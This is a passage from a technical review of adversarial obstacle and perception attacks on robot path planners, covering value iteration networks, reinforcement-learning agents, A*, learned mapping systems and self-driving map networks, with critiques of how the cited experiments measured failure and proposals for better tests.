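The score is zero for every cell on the network's route, so the method places its obstacles beside the route and never on it. Liu and colleagues describe no check that the goal stayed reachable, but under this rule it must have, because the old route was still open. (This assumes that the robot may step diagonally past the corner of an obstacle.)

The rule also lets us work out what an exact planner would have done. An added obstacle can remove routes or make them worse, but it cannot create a better one. If the network's route was a shortest route on the original map, it is still one on the altered map.

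If the best policy under exact value iteration follows a shortest route, an obstacle added beside that route leaves the values along it unchanged, as a phantom obstacle on open floor does. The penalty can only lower the scores of the alternatives, so the action gaps along the route stay the same or widen. Where two moves tie, the planner still keeps to the route if it breaks ties in a fixed order. Accumulation of the kind found in exact value iteration therefore cannot explain why such an obstacle changes the VIN's moves, and the cause must lie in what the network has learned.

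One possible cause is a slightly blurred filter. In the earlier corridor example, walls on both sides added a penalty of 1.04 to each step, so a single obstacle on one side would add 0.52, enough to make the network choose a parallel route of the same length. A blurred filter would also fit two of the regularities. The penalty would spread only to nearby cells, and near a turn there are often several equally short ways to order the same steps, so a small extra penalty can change which one the network chooses. This is a conjecture, because nobody examined the filters.

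The argument is weaker where the network's original route was longer than necessary, as in one example from Liu and colleagues, because the obstacle may then lead the network to take a better route. The shortest route on the altered map still cannot be longer than the network's original route.

### Four outcomes on 5,000 maps

Liu and colleagues compared the network's two routes on each pair of maps by eye. In 2018, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the 5,000-layer network) set out to automate this comparison. They used the 2017 method to add one obstacle to each of 5,000 maps, ran a VIN on both versions of each map, and sorted the pairs of routes into four classes.

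| Outcome on the altered map | Maps | Share | Counted as a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal not reached | 1,632 | 32.6% | Yes |
| Large change of route | 204 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Small detour | 1,076 | 21.5% | No |
| Route unchanged | 2,088 | 41.8% | No |

By this count, 36.7% of the attacks succeeded. If every change of route counts, the figure is 58.2%.

A large change of route doesn't necessarily make the robot travel farther. Wang and colleagues call a change large if the two routes are, at their widest, more than four cells apart both horizontally and vertically. Suppose the goal lies 20 columns east and 10 rows north of the robot on open floor. One shortest route takes ten diagonal steps and then ten straight ones, and another takes the straight steps first. At their widest, these routes are ten cells apart in each direction, so a switch between them counts as a successful attack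 even though they are the same length.

The definition also leaves a pair of routes in neither class if one distance is above four cells and the other is below, since a detour is small only if neither distance exceeds four. This could easily happen when the robot leaves a straight east–west route, passes six rows to the north and returns. The team labelled the example images by hand, so they presumably used their judgement in such cases.

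### What the classifier does

A program assigns two of the four classes without machine learning. It first compares the last cells of the two routes. If they differ, it records that the network did not reach the goal. If all the cells of the two routes match, it records an unchanged route.

For each of the remaining 1,280 pairs, the program draws the two routes in different colours on a blank 28×28 map, and an image classifier labels the change as large or small. The best classifier was a support vector machine, an older method that finds the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. It was right on 97% of the test images, compared with 76% for a convolutional network and 68% for a simpler neural network.

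About 84% of the 1,280 pairs are small detours, so a program that always answered "small detour" would score about 84% on images in the same proportions. The support vector machine does clearly better than this, and both neural networks do worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the path images contain too little pixel information, and the training set too few examples, for neural networks. The support vector machine scored 91% before they balanced the classes by adding flipped and rotated copies of the rarer images.

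The full procedure labels 100 pairs in 0.22 seconds, while a person takes about 300 seconds. Chen and colleagues list it among the defences against adversarial examples, but it does not protect a robot, because it requires the network's routes on both the original map and the altered one. A robot in the field has only one map and has no information about whether anyone has altered it.

### The missing exact planner

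Neither team ran an exact planner on the altered maps. A shortest-path search on a grid of 784 cells takes a tiny fraction of a second, and it would have made the outcomes much easier to interpret:

| VIN on the altered map | Exact planner on the same map | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the goal | Finds no route | The obstacle has closed off the goal |
| Misses the goal | Finds a route | The network has failed |
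| Takes a new route | Finds a route of equal length | The network's excess cost is zero |
| Takes a new route | Finds a shorter route | The network's excess cost is the difference |

The comparison matters most for the 1,632 maps on which the network failed to reach the goal, since these make up 89% of the successful attacks. If every obstacle was beside the old route, and that route reached the goal, the failures are the network's errors. But Wang and colleagues describe small detours as routes that bypass the additional obstacle, which suggests that some obstacles were on the route. A single obstacle could then have blocked the only way to the goal, and they describe no check for this.

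They also do not mention removing maps that the network could not solve in the first place, as Liu and colleagues did. Their program only tests whether the two routes end in the same cell. If the network failed on the original map but succeeded on the altered one, the program would still record that the attack had stopped the network from reaching the goal.

Closed-off goals probably explain few of the 1,632 failures, because a single cell is seldom the only way through a map with scattered obstacles and diagonal moves. If this VIN was about as good as the one Tamar and colleagues trained, which failed on 3% of 28×28 maps, then it probably also failed on few of the maps before the obstacle was added. One well-placed obstacle therefore probably made the network fail on about three maps in ten. That would be a serious weakness, but without results from the exact planner it is only an inference.

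The experiments also did not test the claim about accumulating observation errors that had motivated the first of them. Both teams judged the network's routes as though the added obstacle were real, so the map contained no observation error. If the obstacle had been a false reading, the 2,088 unchanged routes would have counted as ideal responses. A small detour would have delayed the robot slightly, or not at all if the new route was equally short, and a missed goal would still have been a failure.

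Neither team measured the values inside the network or varied $K$. To test directly for accumulation, one could run the same network on both maps, record the largest difference in value after each update, and check whether that difference levels off, grows in proportion to $K$ or grows exponentially.

### Obstacle attacks on Q-learning, DQN and A3C

In 2018, teams that shared some members published similar attacks on three other learning methods, which Chen and colleagues compare in their survey. Q-learning fills a table of action scores by trial and error. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network. A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a network that outputs move probabilities directly, along with an estimate of how good the current state is.

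| Method under attack | How the attack picks cells | Map sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Weighted sum of four geometric factors | 28×28 | Up to 70% precision |
| DQN | Nearly equal action scores; sharp changes in value along the route | 16×16 and 17×17 | Effective, but less so with more training |
| A3C | Barriers across the band where value rises fastest | Ten sizes from 10×10 to 100×100 | At least 91.91% precision |

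Precision here means the share of chosen obstacles that had the intended effect. The teams did not all define that effect the same way, so these percentages do not show which method is most fragile. They also can't be compared with the 36.7% for the VIN.

The attack on Q-learning resembles the one on VINs. It gives a cell a higher score if the cell is close to the agent's original route or to a selected key point. The score also depends on the cell's position relative to a line through that point and on the angle between the directions from the point to the cell and to the goal. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, sets the weights of these factors, and the attacker tries the ten highest-scoring cells. As in the VIN attack, these rules are based on the geometry of the map and explain little about how the algorithm produces an error.

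Bai, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples Construction Towards White-Box Q Table Variation in DQN Pathfinding Training*, came closer to an explanation. One part of their method looks for cells whose preferred direction differs from a neighbour's. It selects the 3% of cells on the map with the smallest difference in score between moving right and moving down. When those are the two best moves, this difference is the action gap. In an example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, six of seven candidate cells disturbed the route. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.46 at those six cells and was 0.70 at the seventh, which had no effect. This pattern is consistent with the half-gap rule, but one map is very little evidence.

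The attack slowed the DQN agent's learning, but with enough training the agent still found a route despite the obstacle. The agent was evidently still learning on the altered map, so this experiment measured interference with training as well as with the finished planner. A VIN cannot adapt in this way because it has to plan on a new map with the weights it already has.

The A3C attack covered by far the widest range of maps. It placed barriers across the part of the map where the value rises fastest towards the goal, and successful attacks were also used to train the agent to resist them. An A3C agent does not run value iteration over the map when it picks a move, so an obstacle attack can work without repeated value updates. Some of the successes may also be unavoidable detours. The survey describes the attack's effect as a failure to reach the goal or a longer travel time, and a barrier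 across the shortest route can lengthen an exact planner's journey too.

### The same kind of attack on an exact planner

Szvoren, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, attacked A\*, a search algorithm that uses no neural network. A\* finds shortest paths by combining the distance travelled so far with an estimate of the distance remaining. With a suitable estimate, it is an exact planner.

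The attacker first runs A\* to find the robot's route. It then runs A\* again with an obstacle at each successive position on that route, and keeps the obstacle that lengthens the journey most. Malicious software inserts this false obstacle into the robot's cost map, the grid of travel costs it plans on, while the physical environment stays the same. The obstacle must be large enough to force a substantial detour but must leave the goal reachable. The two VIN papers do not describe a check for reachability.

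Szvoren and colleagues drove a simulated wheeled TurtleBot from the centre of a warehouse to 23 goals. They also tested a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot on three small real maps. They ran each route three times with the attack and three times without it, and report 157 runs in all.

| Environment | Mean delay | Increase in travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated warehouse | 17.78 s | 36.01% |
| Real tunnel | 10.07 s | 86.08% |
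| Real turn | 0.23 s | 1.75% |
| Real T-wall | 1.57 s | 9.65% |

The reported success rate was 91.3% in simulation and 100% on the real robot. Success depended largely on whether the obstacle appeared before the robot passed its position, because the attacker searched for the best place while the robot was driving. The attack on the real turn therefore succeeded in every run but hardly delayed the robot. In the tunnel, where there were few alternatives, the same attack nearly doubled the travel time.

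Szvoren and colleagues call these delays a vulnerability of A\* and ask for more robust planning algorithms. Their results better support their other conclusion, that robustness depends on the environment as well as the algorithm. A\* found the best route on the corrupted map, so the false obstacle caused the delay.

A VIN that takes a detour under the same attack is no more at fault than A\*, unless its route is longer than the one A\* finds. (The 36.01% delay for A\* and the 36.7% success rate against the VIN look alike only by coincidence, since one measures travel time and the other counts maps.)

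Other classical planners are also vulnerable. Szvoren and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which small changes to the physical environment raised motion planners' failure rates to as much as 95% and collision rates to 90%. The failures came from changes that stopped the planner from finding a path, while the collisions came from obstacles in the robot's blind spots. The robot missed those obstacles, so its readings were false.

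Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, compared classical planners and learned policies more directly by testing both with obstacles from the same method. They calculated which parts of the space a robot arm at a table occupies in many of its collision-free positions, giving extra weight to positions with good freedom of movement and clearance. They then placed boxes 5 cm wide where they would block the most of this space, without using the planner under attack.

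The classical planners included RRT, which searches by growing trees of randomly sampled arm positions. The learned policies were OpenVLA and π0.5, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The table gives their success rates, with the results for RRT taken from one of the test scenes:

| System | Placement of boxes | 1 box | 3 boxes | 5 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
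| RRT | Random | 88.0% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| RRT | Targeted | 79.6% | 31.8% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | Random | 45.6% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| OpenVLA | Targeted | 34.0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | Random | 58.6% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| π0.5 | Targeted | 47.4% | 14.2% | 0% |

Five random boxes had little effect, but five targeted ones reduced every system's success rate to zero. Tang and colleagues conclude that narrow passages are a weakness that classical planners and learned policies share. These results don't show how much of the failure was avoidable. If the boxes blocked every possible path, no planner could have succeeded. But the classical planners had only five seconds and one attempt, so their failures don't prove that no path existed.

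The systems failed in different ways. When the task became infeasible, the classical planners typically reported that they had found no path. The learned policies often slowed down near an obstacle, drifted into it, and then oscillated or got stuck. A VIN cannot report failure either. If an added obstacle has closed off the goal, the network is still at fault for driving into the obstacle, though not for failing to arrive.

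## Perturbation tests of whole navigation systems

The obstacle experiments altered the map directly. A robot in the field usually has to build its map from sensor readings, estimate its position, plan a route and drive it, and an error can enter at any of these stages. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, states that errors in perception propagate and amplify through the later stages. This doesn't always happen, because a phantom obstacle far from any useful route leaves the drive unchanged. Determining whether an error has grown requires measuring it after each stage.

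### Locating the fault

A useful test plans the same trip four times. An exact planner and the network's planner each work once from the correct map and once from the map that the robot built with its sensors. The tester then drives all four routes in the real environment, or in a simulator, and records what they cost. Suppose the results are these:

| | Correct map | Map from the sensors |
|---|---|---|
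| Exact planner | 10 | 12 |
| Network's planner | 10 | 15 |

The whole system loses 5 compared with the best possible route. Write $C(p, m)$ for the real cost of the route that planner $p$ makes from map $m$, with $E$ for the exact planner, $N$ for the network, $M$ for the correct map and $\hat M$ for the robot's own. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$C(N,\hat M)-C(E,M)=\underbrace{C(E,\hat M)-C(E,M)}_{\text{faulty map: }2}+\underbrace{C(N,\hat M)-C(E,\hat M)}_{\text{network: }3}.$$

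The fourth run, the network on the correct map, shows whether the network's share is related to the map error. The network plans perfectly on the correct map and loses 3 on the faulty one, so it is fragile. If its path cost had been 13 on the correct map as well, it would be a poor planner that map errors make no worse.

The network's share can be negative, because a network that ignores a phantom obstacle avoids the detour that the exact planner takes. Excess cost penalizes the network for the same choice, so both figures are worth recording. A run that never reaches the goal has no defined cost, so the tester can compare success rates instead or assign every failure a fixed large cost.

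### Changing one input at a time

The four runs separate the map from the planner, but they don't show which input errors do the damage. For that, the tester alters one input and keeps the others correct. In a VIN the inputs act in quite different ways:

| Altered input | Effect inside a VIN |
|---|---|
| Camera pixels | Changes the reward map, possibly in many cells at once |
| One map cell | Changes the rewards near that cell, then values up to about $K$ cells away |
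| Robot's position | Changes no values, but the network reads the scores at the wrong cell |
| Goal | Moves the peak of the values and so changes them wherever the goal's value reaches |

A position error is easy to overlook because every value on the map stays correct. On open floor, the best move from a neighbouring cell is usually a good move from the robot's own cell. But near the entrance to a side corridor, a robot that believes it is one cell ahead of its true position turns too early and hits the wall.

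Altering the pixels of the camera image tests the whole system, including the perception stage, which is skipped when map cells are altered directly. If a network still plans well with wrong cells but fails when its camera image is slightly blurred, its perception stage is turning the blur into larger or more harmful map errors than those in the cell test.

After adding an obstacle to the map, a tester can check the network's planned route both in the unchanged environment, where the obstacle is a false reading, and in an environment that contains the obstacle, where it is a real change. The network needs to plan only once for both checks, as long as the robot takes no new sensor readings on the way.

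The alterations should vary in size and place. On a 28×28 map, a tester can flip each of the 784 cells separately. The average damage is the expected effect of one random flip, and the maximum is the worst case. Sorting the results by position shows whether the damage comes from doorways, cells beside the route or elsewhere. There are 306,936 possible pairs of cells, which is still few enough to test on a small network. Camera images have too many possible changes to test them all, so the tester has to search for harmful ones. A search can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as what it found. If it finds no harmful changes, the network may be robust, but the search may also have missed them.

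For every alteration, the tester records success, collisions, real cost and excess cost. If the planner's values are visible, it is also useful to record the value error by distance from the altered cell. With exact value iteration, correct movement rules and a single wrong reward, the error cannot grow as it spreads. If the error in a learned planner is 0.1 next to the altered cell and 0.3 ten cells away, the updates have enlarged it. The network's values on the altered map should be compared with its values on the original map rather than with an exact planner's values, because learned values can be on a different scale and a network may plan well with a deliberately wrong model, as one of the systems below illustrates.

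The sample should include environments where the unaltered system already fails, with their share reported separately. Otherwise, readers could easily blame the alteration for failures that would have happened without it.

### The Mars experiment

In 2016, Tamar and colleagues came close to a test of this kind with overhead photographs of Mars. They cut the photographs into 128×128-pixel patches and laid a 16×16 grid over each. A cell counted as an obstacle if any ground in it sloped by 10 degrees or more, according to a separate elevation database. The VIN received only the photograph, in which steep ground is hard to recognise, and learned to imitate the shortest paths.

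The network reached the goal in 84.8% of runs, compared with 90.3% for a conventional planner using a trained classifier's obstacle map. The planner's result depends on that classifier, and a better one would raise it, although Tamar and colleagues present 90.3% as the best performance achievable without elevation data.

An exact planner with the true obstacle map would always succeed when the goal is reachable. The drop from 100% to 90.3% therefore measures how much the classifier's mistakes reduce a good planner's success rate, and is a sound example of perception limiting planning.

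The further drop from 90.3% to 84.8% is harder to interpret because the VIN used both a different planner and its own estimate of where the obstacles were, learned without obstacle labels. The drop may reflect worse planning, a worse map, or both. Running the VIN's planning layers on the classifier's map, and exact value iteration on the VIN's reward map, would have helped separate these effects. On correct synthetic maps of the same size, a similar VIN failed in only 0.7% of runs. This suggests that perception caused most of the failures on Mars, though steep ground on Mars forms different shapes from randomly scattered obstacles.

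The experiment also tested only one level of error, the one the photographs happened to produce, so it doesn't show how either system responds as the error grows. Two systems could both score 84.8% here, yet slightly worse photographs might sharply lower one's score and hardly change the other's.

### One plan or many

The effect of a map error also depends on how often the robot observes its surroundings and replans. A robot that replans after each observation can correct some errors that would persist to the end of the route if it planned only once, though it corrects some kinds better than others.

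A robot tends to correct a missed obstacle as it drives towards it, because it sees the obstacle from closer and more clearly and plans a way round. A phantom obstacle can stay on the map, because the robot turns away from it and may never look there again. If the sensor is at fault, each new observation repeats the error.

Replanning can even cause a failure that a single plan would avoid. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by going left in 10 steps or right in 12, and a phantom obstacle appears on the left-hand route in every second frame. The first frame is clean, so the robot steps left, which leaves 9 steps on that side and 13 on the other. In the second frame the left looks blocked, so the robot steps back to the right. The third frame is clean, so it steps left again. An exact planner that treats each new frame as correct will repeat this forever, although a single plan made at the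 start, with or without the phantom obstacle, would have reached the goal in at most 12 steps.

Remembering earlier observations prevents this particular failure. *Cognitive Mapping and Planning for Visual Navigation* (Gupta, Tolani and colleagues, 2017) describes CMP, a navigation network with such a memory. CMP turns each first-person camera image into a small overhead map centred on the robot, merges it with earlier observations, and plans on the result using a hierarchical VIN, which performs value iteration.

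For each map cell, CMP stores an estimate $f$ and a confidence $c$. If the current image gives $f'$ with confidence $c'$, the update is

$$f \leftarrow \frac{c f + c' f'}{c+c'}, \qquad c \leftarrow c+c'.$$

The estimate is thus a running average that gives more weight to confident observations. If a phantom obstacle appears in one observation and is absent from the next four, all with equal confidence, it falls to a fifth of its original value. If the network was five times as confident about the phantom as about each later observation, it takes five observations without the obstacle to halve that value. In the left-or-right example, the average settles near one half, and the robot then keeps to one route.

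Gupta and colleagues plot the values during one run in which the correction worked. The robot entered a room it had planned to cross and found the way blocked. The values along the route through that room fell, and the robot took another route to the goal.

### Errors from moving the map

Because the map is centred on the robot, CMP has to shift and rotate all of it after every move. An error in the measured movement therefore displaces everything the robot saw earlier. Suppose the robot overestimates its rotation by half a degree on each of 40 turns and steps. The old map ends up 20 degrees out, and a wall 5 metres away appears 1.7 metres from its true position, more than four of the robot's 40 cm steps. If the half-degree errors are equally likely in either direction, they typically add up to only about 3 degrees, which puts the wall 28 cm out. Consistent errors do far more harm than random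 ones of the same size, as they do with false costs along a route.

Shifting the map can also blur it. When the shifted map does not line up with the grid, CMP fills in each cell by interpolating between its neighbours. If the robot moves half a cell at a time, each shift replaces every cell with the average of two. A wall one cell thick then keeps 37.5% of its strength at its strongest point after four shifts, and about 25% after ten. The wall also spreads over several cells, and a planner that treats walls as penalties may find a way through it.

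It is not known how much either effect harms CMP. Gupta and colleagues gave the simulated robot exact measurements of its own movements, which they describe as a central limitation. All its turns were 90 degrees and all its steps were the same length, which may also have kept the map aligned with the grid. One could test the warping by adding a small rotation error to each reported movement, leaving the camera images unchanged, and comparing the results with those of an exact planner on the same displaced maps.

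Gupta and colleagues did trace failures to the map in one comparison, which used a conventional system that marks obstacles on a grid by geometry and then takes the shortest path. In 1,000 trials in a building that was new to it, this system reached the goal 90.7% of the time with a depth camera and 17.7% with ordinary colour images. The planner and the exact position information were the same, so the difference came from the map. They found both kinds of false reading in it: stray points that the planner took for obstacles, and blank walls that the geometry missed and the robot drove into. On the same trials, CMP reached the goal 88.7% of the time with depth and 80.6% with colour, so it depended much less on the sensor.

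They also state that training the mapper and planner together makes the planner more robust to the mapper's errors. None of their experiments tests this directly. The closest one replaced the learned mapper with a geometric one, which lowered the success rate within 39 steps from 79.5% to 62.9%. But the geometric mapper produced poorer maps of free space, and it could not predict what lay beyond the camera's view, as the learned one sometimes could. The result therefore shows that the learned maps were more useful to the planner, but not that the planner tolerated their errors.

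On a real wheeled robot that estimated its own movements, CMP succeeded in 34 of 50 runs. Ten of the 16 failures were collisions, scrapes or trips over rods on the floor. In the other six, the robot failed to get around an obstacle, possibly because it misperceived it. These runs are the first to include movement error, but they also use real images instead of simulated ones, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

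### Training around an incomplete map

*Differentiable Algorithm Networks for Composable Robot Learning* (Karkus, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared joint and separate training much more directly. A Differentiable Algorithm Network, or DAN, joins several standard robot algorithms into one neural network. The paper's DAN had a vision module, a filter that estimates the robot's position, a planner that runs value iteration and, in the hardest task, a local controller that can override the planner's move.

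They tested it in 500 simulated mazes with furniture, adding one difficulty at a time, which lets readers see where the errors come from. In the separately trained system below, each module learned to be accurate by itself, and the planner assumed the robot was at its most likely position. In the jointly trained system, all or most modules learned together to imitate an expert's moves.

| Difficulty | Separate: success | Separate: runs with a collision | Joint: success | Joint: runs with a collision |
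|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known position, complete map | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Unknown position | 94.4% | 11.4% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Also camera images instead of exact obstacle readings | 95.2% | 13.2% | 98.8% | 0.8% |
| Also no furniture on the map | 89.6% | 7.0% | 99.4% | 0.2% |

For the separately trained system, uncertainty about its position caused most of the collisions, and the camera images added few. Leaving the furniture off the map then lowered its success rate by a further 5.6 points. In that task, the system added each obstacle it met to its map and replanned.

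This replanning could go wrong, and some robots evidently drove into furniture again and again. Each run earned 20 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for each collision, and the average reward was −29.4. Since most runs reached the goal and earned a positive reward, the 7% with collisions must have lost more than 400 points on average, which takes over 40 collisions each. A likely cause is that a robot with a wrong estimate of its position marks the obstacle in the wrong place, finds the cell in front of it still free on the map, and tries again. Karkus and colleagues point out that adding obstacles to a map assumes the robot's position is known.

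Joint training almost removed the effect of the missing furniture. However, the table overstates the effect of training, because only the jointly trained system had a local controller in the last task. When the same four modules were trained separately, success was 66.0%. It rose to 76.6% when the controller was trained with the other modules fixed, and to 99.4% when all four were trained together. Training therefore did produce a gain, and a large part of that gain came from letting the modules adapt to one another.

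The furniture missing from the map was visible to the camera, and the controller learned when to overrule a plan that led into it, so the result does not show that value iteration itself had become robust to map errors. In both training and testing, the map always omitted furniture and never showed walls that did not exist. A network trained only on the first kind of error may not learn to handle the second.

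The effect of joint training on the planner is clearer in the simplest task, where the position is known and the map is correct. Karkus and colleagues replaced the movement rule with one that is the same in every cell, as in a VIN. With the most accurate rule of that kind, the planner succeeded in 34.2% of runs, and 65.8% of runs included a collision. Joint training brought success back to 100% by inflating the penalty for collisions, which keeps the robot away from walls that its movement rule can't represent.

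With the number of value updates cut to 25, too few for most of the mazes, success fell to 59.0% with an accurate movement model and rose to 97.8% after joint training. The trained model predicted that each move would carry the robot farther than it really does, so the goal's value spread across the maze in fewer updates. Comparing this planner's model or values with the correct ones would show a large error, even though the robot drives well. These experiments don't show how such a distorted model reacts to a wrong map cell.

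### Attacks on learned driving maps

The most recent measurements of how map errors affect planning come from self-driving cars. Unlike the VIN on Mars, CMP and the DAN, these driving systems do not plan by value iteration. They use forms of A\* search or networks that output a path directly, so the results show how perception errors reach a planner in general but do not measure the gain of a learned value update.

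Many of these cars no longer rely on maps drawn in advance. Instead, a network uses images from cameras all round the car to draw the road boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings as the car drives. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, found that such networks tend to draw symmetrical roads. In 100 scenes where only one side of the road turns off, as at a fork, the widely used network MapTR drew a symmetrical road about a third of the time, without any interference.

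They then tested whether a bright light or a printed board beside the road would make this worse. One version of the attack aimed to hide a turn, and another aimed to make the turn appear too early. The table gives the accuracy of the predicted boundaries (average precision, from 0 to 100) and the effect on a Hybrid A\* planner that used the map.

| Interference | Hidden turn: accuracy | Hidden turn: scenes with an unreachable goal | Early turn: accuracy | Early turn: scenes with an unsafe path |
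|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 27% | 48.9 | 10% |
| Light, random search | 43.3 | 34% | 47.3 | 22% |
| Light, optimised | 39.9 | 44% | 46.2 | 27% |
| Board, random search | 44.7 | 33% | 46.6 | 11% |
| Board, optimised | 39.0 | 44% | 44.2 | 21% |

With the attack, the planner failed to find a path to at least one of its goals in 44% of scenes. It failed in 27% without the attack, so the attack added 17 points. The comparison does not include the same planner on the true map, so it is unclear how many of the original 27% are due to MapTR's errors and how many to the planner or the choice of goals.

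The random search also tried many random arrangements and kept the one that worked best, so it doesn't test the effect of random errors. A light that happened to stand by the road would probably do less damage than the table suggests. The optimised attacks made the goal unreachable in 10 or 11 more scenes out of 100 than the random search did, a difference that could partly be chance.

Map accuracy was a poor predictor of unsafe paths. In the early-turn attack, the optimised light lowered map accuracy by only 2.7 points but raised the share of unsafe paths from 10% to 27%. The optimised board lowered accuracy by 4.7 points but did less harm. Slightly displacing a boundary where the car has to turn hardly changes accuracy averaged over the whole map, but it moves the planned path across the real edge of the road.

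Lou and colleagues repeated the attacks with a real car in eight places on closed roads. Without interference, the network drew the turn correctly in seven. The light hid the turn in all eight places, and the board hid it in seven. The early-turn attack worked in only three places with the light and two with the board. In another test, a passing vehicle that briefly covered the turn caused the same kind of error without any attacker. The researchers scored only the maps in these trials, not the driving.

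In the preprint *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that ordinary conditions might cause. Their method, MIRAGE, uses an image generator trained on driving scenes to vary shadows, wet patches and road texture while keeping the road layout the same. Again using MapTR, they compared MIRAGE with direct pixel changes and with the printed board of Lou and colleagues, and passed the maps to an A\* planner.

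| Aim and method | Change in detected boundaries | Paths off the road | False stops | Paths with a higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove boundaries: pixel changes | −72.0% | 55% | 34% | 95% |
| Remove boundaries: printed board | −19.2% | 39% | 20% | 95% |
| Remove boundaries: MIRAGE | −57.7% | 52% | 33% | 96% |
| Add boundaries: pixel changes | −20% | 11% | 25% | 92% |
| Add boundaries: printed board | −1% | 3% | 5% | 87% |
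| Add boundaries: MIRAGE | +21% | 15% | 33% | 93% |

According to the paper's summary, MIRAGE corrupted 96% of planned paths. That figure comes from the last column, which counts any increase in the planner's path cost, however small. A high figure there doesn't necessarily mean that the paths became much worse. The printed board in the second group corrupted 87% of paths by this measure, although it changed the number of boundaries by only 1% and sent only 3% of paths off the road.

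The off-road figures are more informative, but they too depend on the choice of reference. Wang and colleagues counted a path as off the road if it crossed a boundary in MapTR's own map of the unaltered scene. Their count therefore omits crossings of real boundaries that MapTR missed and includes crossings of boundaries it falsely detected. Lou and colleagues compared paths with the true boundaries, which is a better test of safety. "False stops" is also a broad category, since it includes paths that deviate sideways by more than 3.5 metres from the original.

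Map errors that arise without deliberate perturbation can also lead a planner badly wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 150 unmodified scenes in which MapTR had made its worst mistakes, in three groups of 50. In the group with a mixture of missing and invented boundaries, 28% of planned paths left the road. This is not a typical failure rate, because they chose the scenes for their errors.

Both teams also tested VAD, a network that plans a path from camera images and builds a map as an intermediate step. In the tests by Lou and colleagues, the average error of its path over the next three seconds rose from 0.77 to 3.71 metres. MIRAGE moved the path by an average of 0.54 metres. These figures are hard to compare because the second measures the distance from VAD's original path, and Wang and colleagues had designed their images to mislead MapTR, not VAD.

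Both studies score the planned path rather than the driven one, so they don't measure the effect of replanning. Lou and colleagues note that the interference fades once the car has passed the light or the board. The next images could then restore the turn in time, or the car might already have missed it. Averaging over frames weighted by confidence, as CMP does, might not help much, because MapTR's confidence was higher when it wrongly drew a symmetrical road than when it drew an asymmetrical one.

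### Standard sets of corruptions

Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed list of ordinary faults to every system, rather than searching for the worst case as attacks do. Lou and colleagues cite MapBench, a 2024 benchmark in which driving-map networks became markedly less accurate under bad weather and sensor failures. Their own early-turn results show that such losses can't be converted into a rate of bad plans.

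The 2021 RobustNav benchmark measures how often trained agents reach their goals in simulated rooms when something interferes with their vision or movement. It corrupts the camera images, for instance with blur or poor light, and separately corrupts the robot's movements, for instance with drift. Testing these separately is useful because an agent that copes with blur may still fail when its wheels pull to one side. But the baseline agents it introduced choose moves from a learned memory of what they have seen, without value iteration or an explicit map. Because there is no map to give to an exact planner, the results don't show whether an agent that fails in poor light misjudged the room or chose a bad route through it.

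## Training on perturbed maps and planning for the worst case

A VIN trained only on correct maps cannot learn from that training how much to rely on a map. A designer can add errors to the training maps, so that the network trains on inaccurate maps before a robot depends on it. The designer can also change the planning step so that it plans for the worst world compatible with the map.

### The right move on an altered map

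Imitation training needs a correct move for every map. Suppose the shortest route on a training map leads through a doorway, and the trainer marks the doorway as blocked. If the mark represents a real obstacle, such as a crate, the trainer has to rerun the exact planner on the altered map, and the correct move is the first step of the detour. If the mark represents a sensor fault, the doorway is still open and the original move is still correct.

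Keeping the old label after a real change would train the network to drive into crates. Recomputing the label after a false reading does less harm, because the network then learns the detour that an exact planner would take on the same map. Training this way may reduce the network's excess cost on faulty maps, but it cannot reduce the loss caused by the sensor's errors.

Random noise training usually flips each cell with a small probability $\eta$ and takes the label from the original map. The network can then learn how reliable a marked obstacle is. If a share $\rho$ of the cells are real obstacles, the probability that a marked cell is one of them is

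$$q=\frac{\rho(1-\eta)}{\rho(1-\eta)+(1-\rho)\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, $q$ is 98% when obstacles cover 30% of the map and 50% when they cover only 1%. A planner using the same sensor should therefore behave differently in a cluttered warehouse than in an empty hall, and a network trained with noise in one may rely too much or too little on its map in the other.

Imitation also doesn't account for how bad a mistake is. In the earlier example, with a detour of 20 extra steps and a collision penalty of 100, the detour is better if more than 20% of the marked obstacles are real. If 40% are real, the direct route is still the correct label in 60% of cases, so the network gives it the highest probability. Reinforcement learning would favour the detour because it minimises the expected total of steps and collision penalties instead of matching labels.

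### Training on the worst alteration

Adversarial training replaces the random alteration with the most harmful one that the trainer can find:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_m\Big[\max_{m'\in B(m)}\ell\big(f_\theta(m'),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is a training map, $B(m)$ the set of allowed alterations, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The correct move $y$ comes from $m$ if the alterations are false readings and from the altered map $m'$ if they are real changes.

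In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2018) tried low-compute adversarial training on the A3C agents they had attacked with barriers. Of the 16 sample barriers they list, 12 kept the agent from the goal, three delayed its arrival to between 85 and 109 seconds, and one had no effect.

For each map, they picked one successful barrier at random, retrained the agent with that barrier in place, and tested it on all the other successful barriers for the same map. They call the share of these that no longer worked the immune precision. Traditional adversarial training, their main comparison, uses many barriers instead of one. They ran the experiment on 1,000 maps of each size, and these are the results for four of the ten sizes:

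| Map size | Immune precision, one barrier | Training time, one barrier | Training time, many barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 98.64% | 256 s | 984 s |
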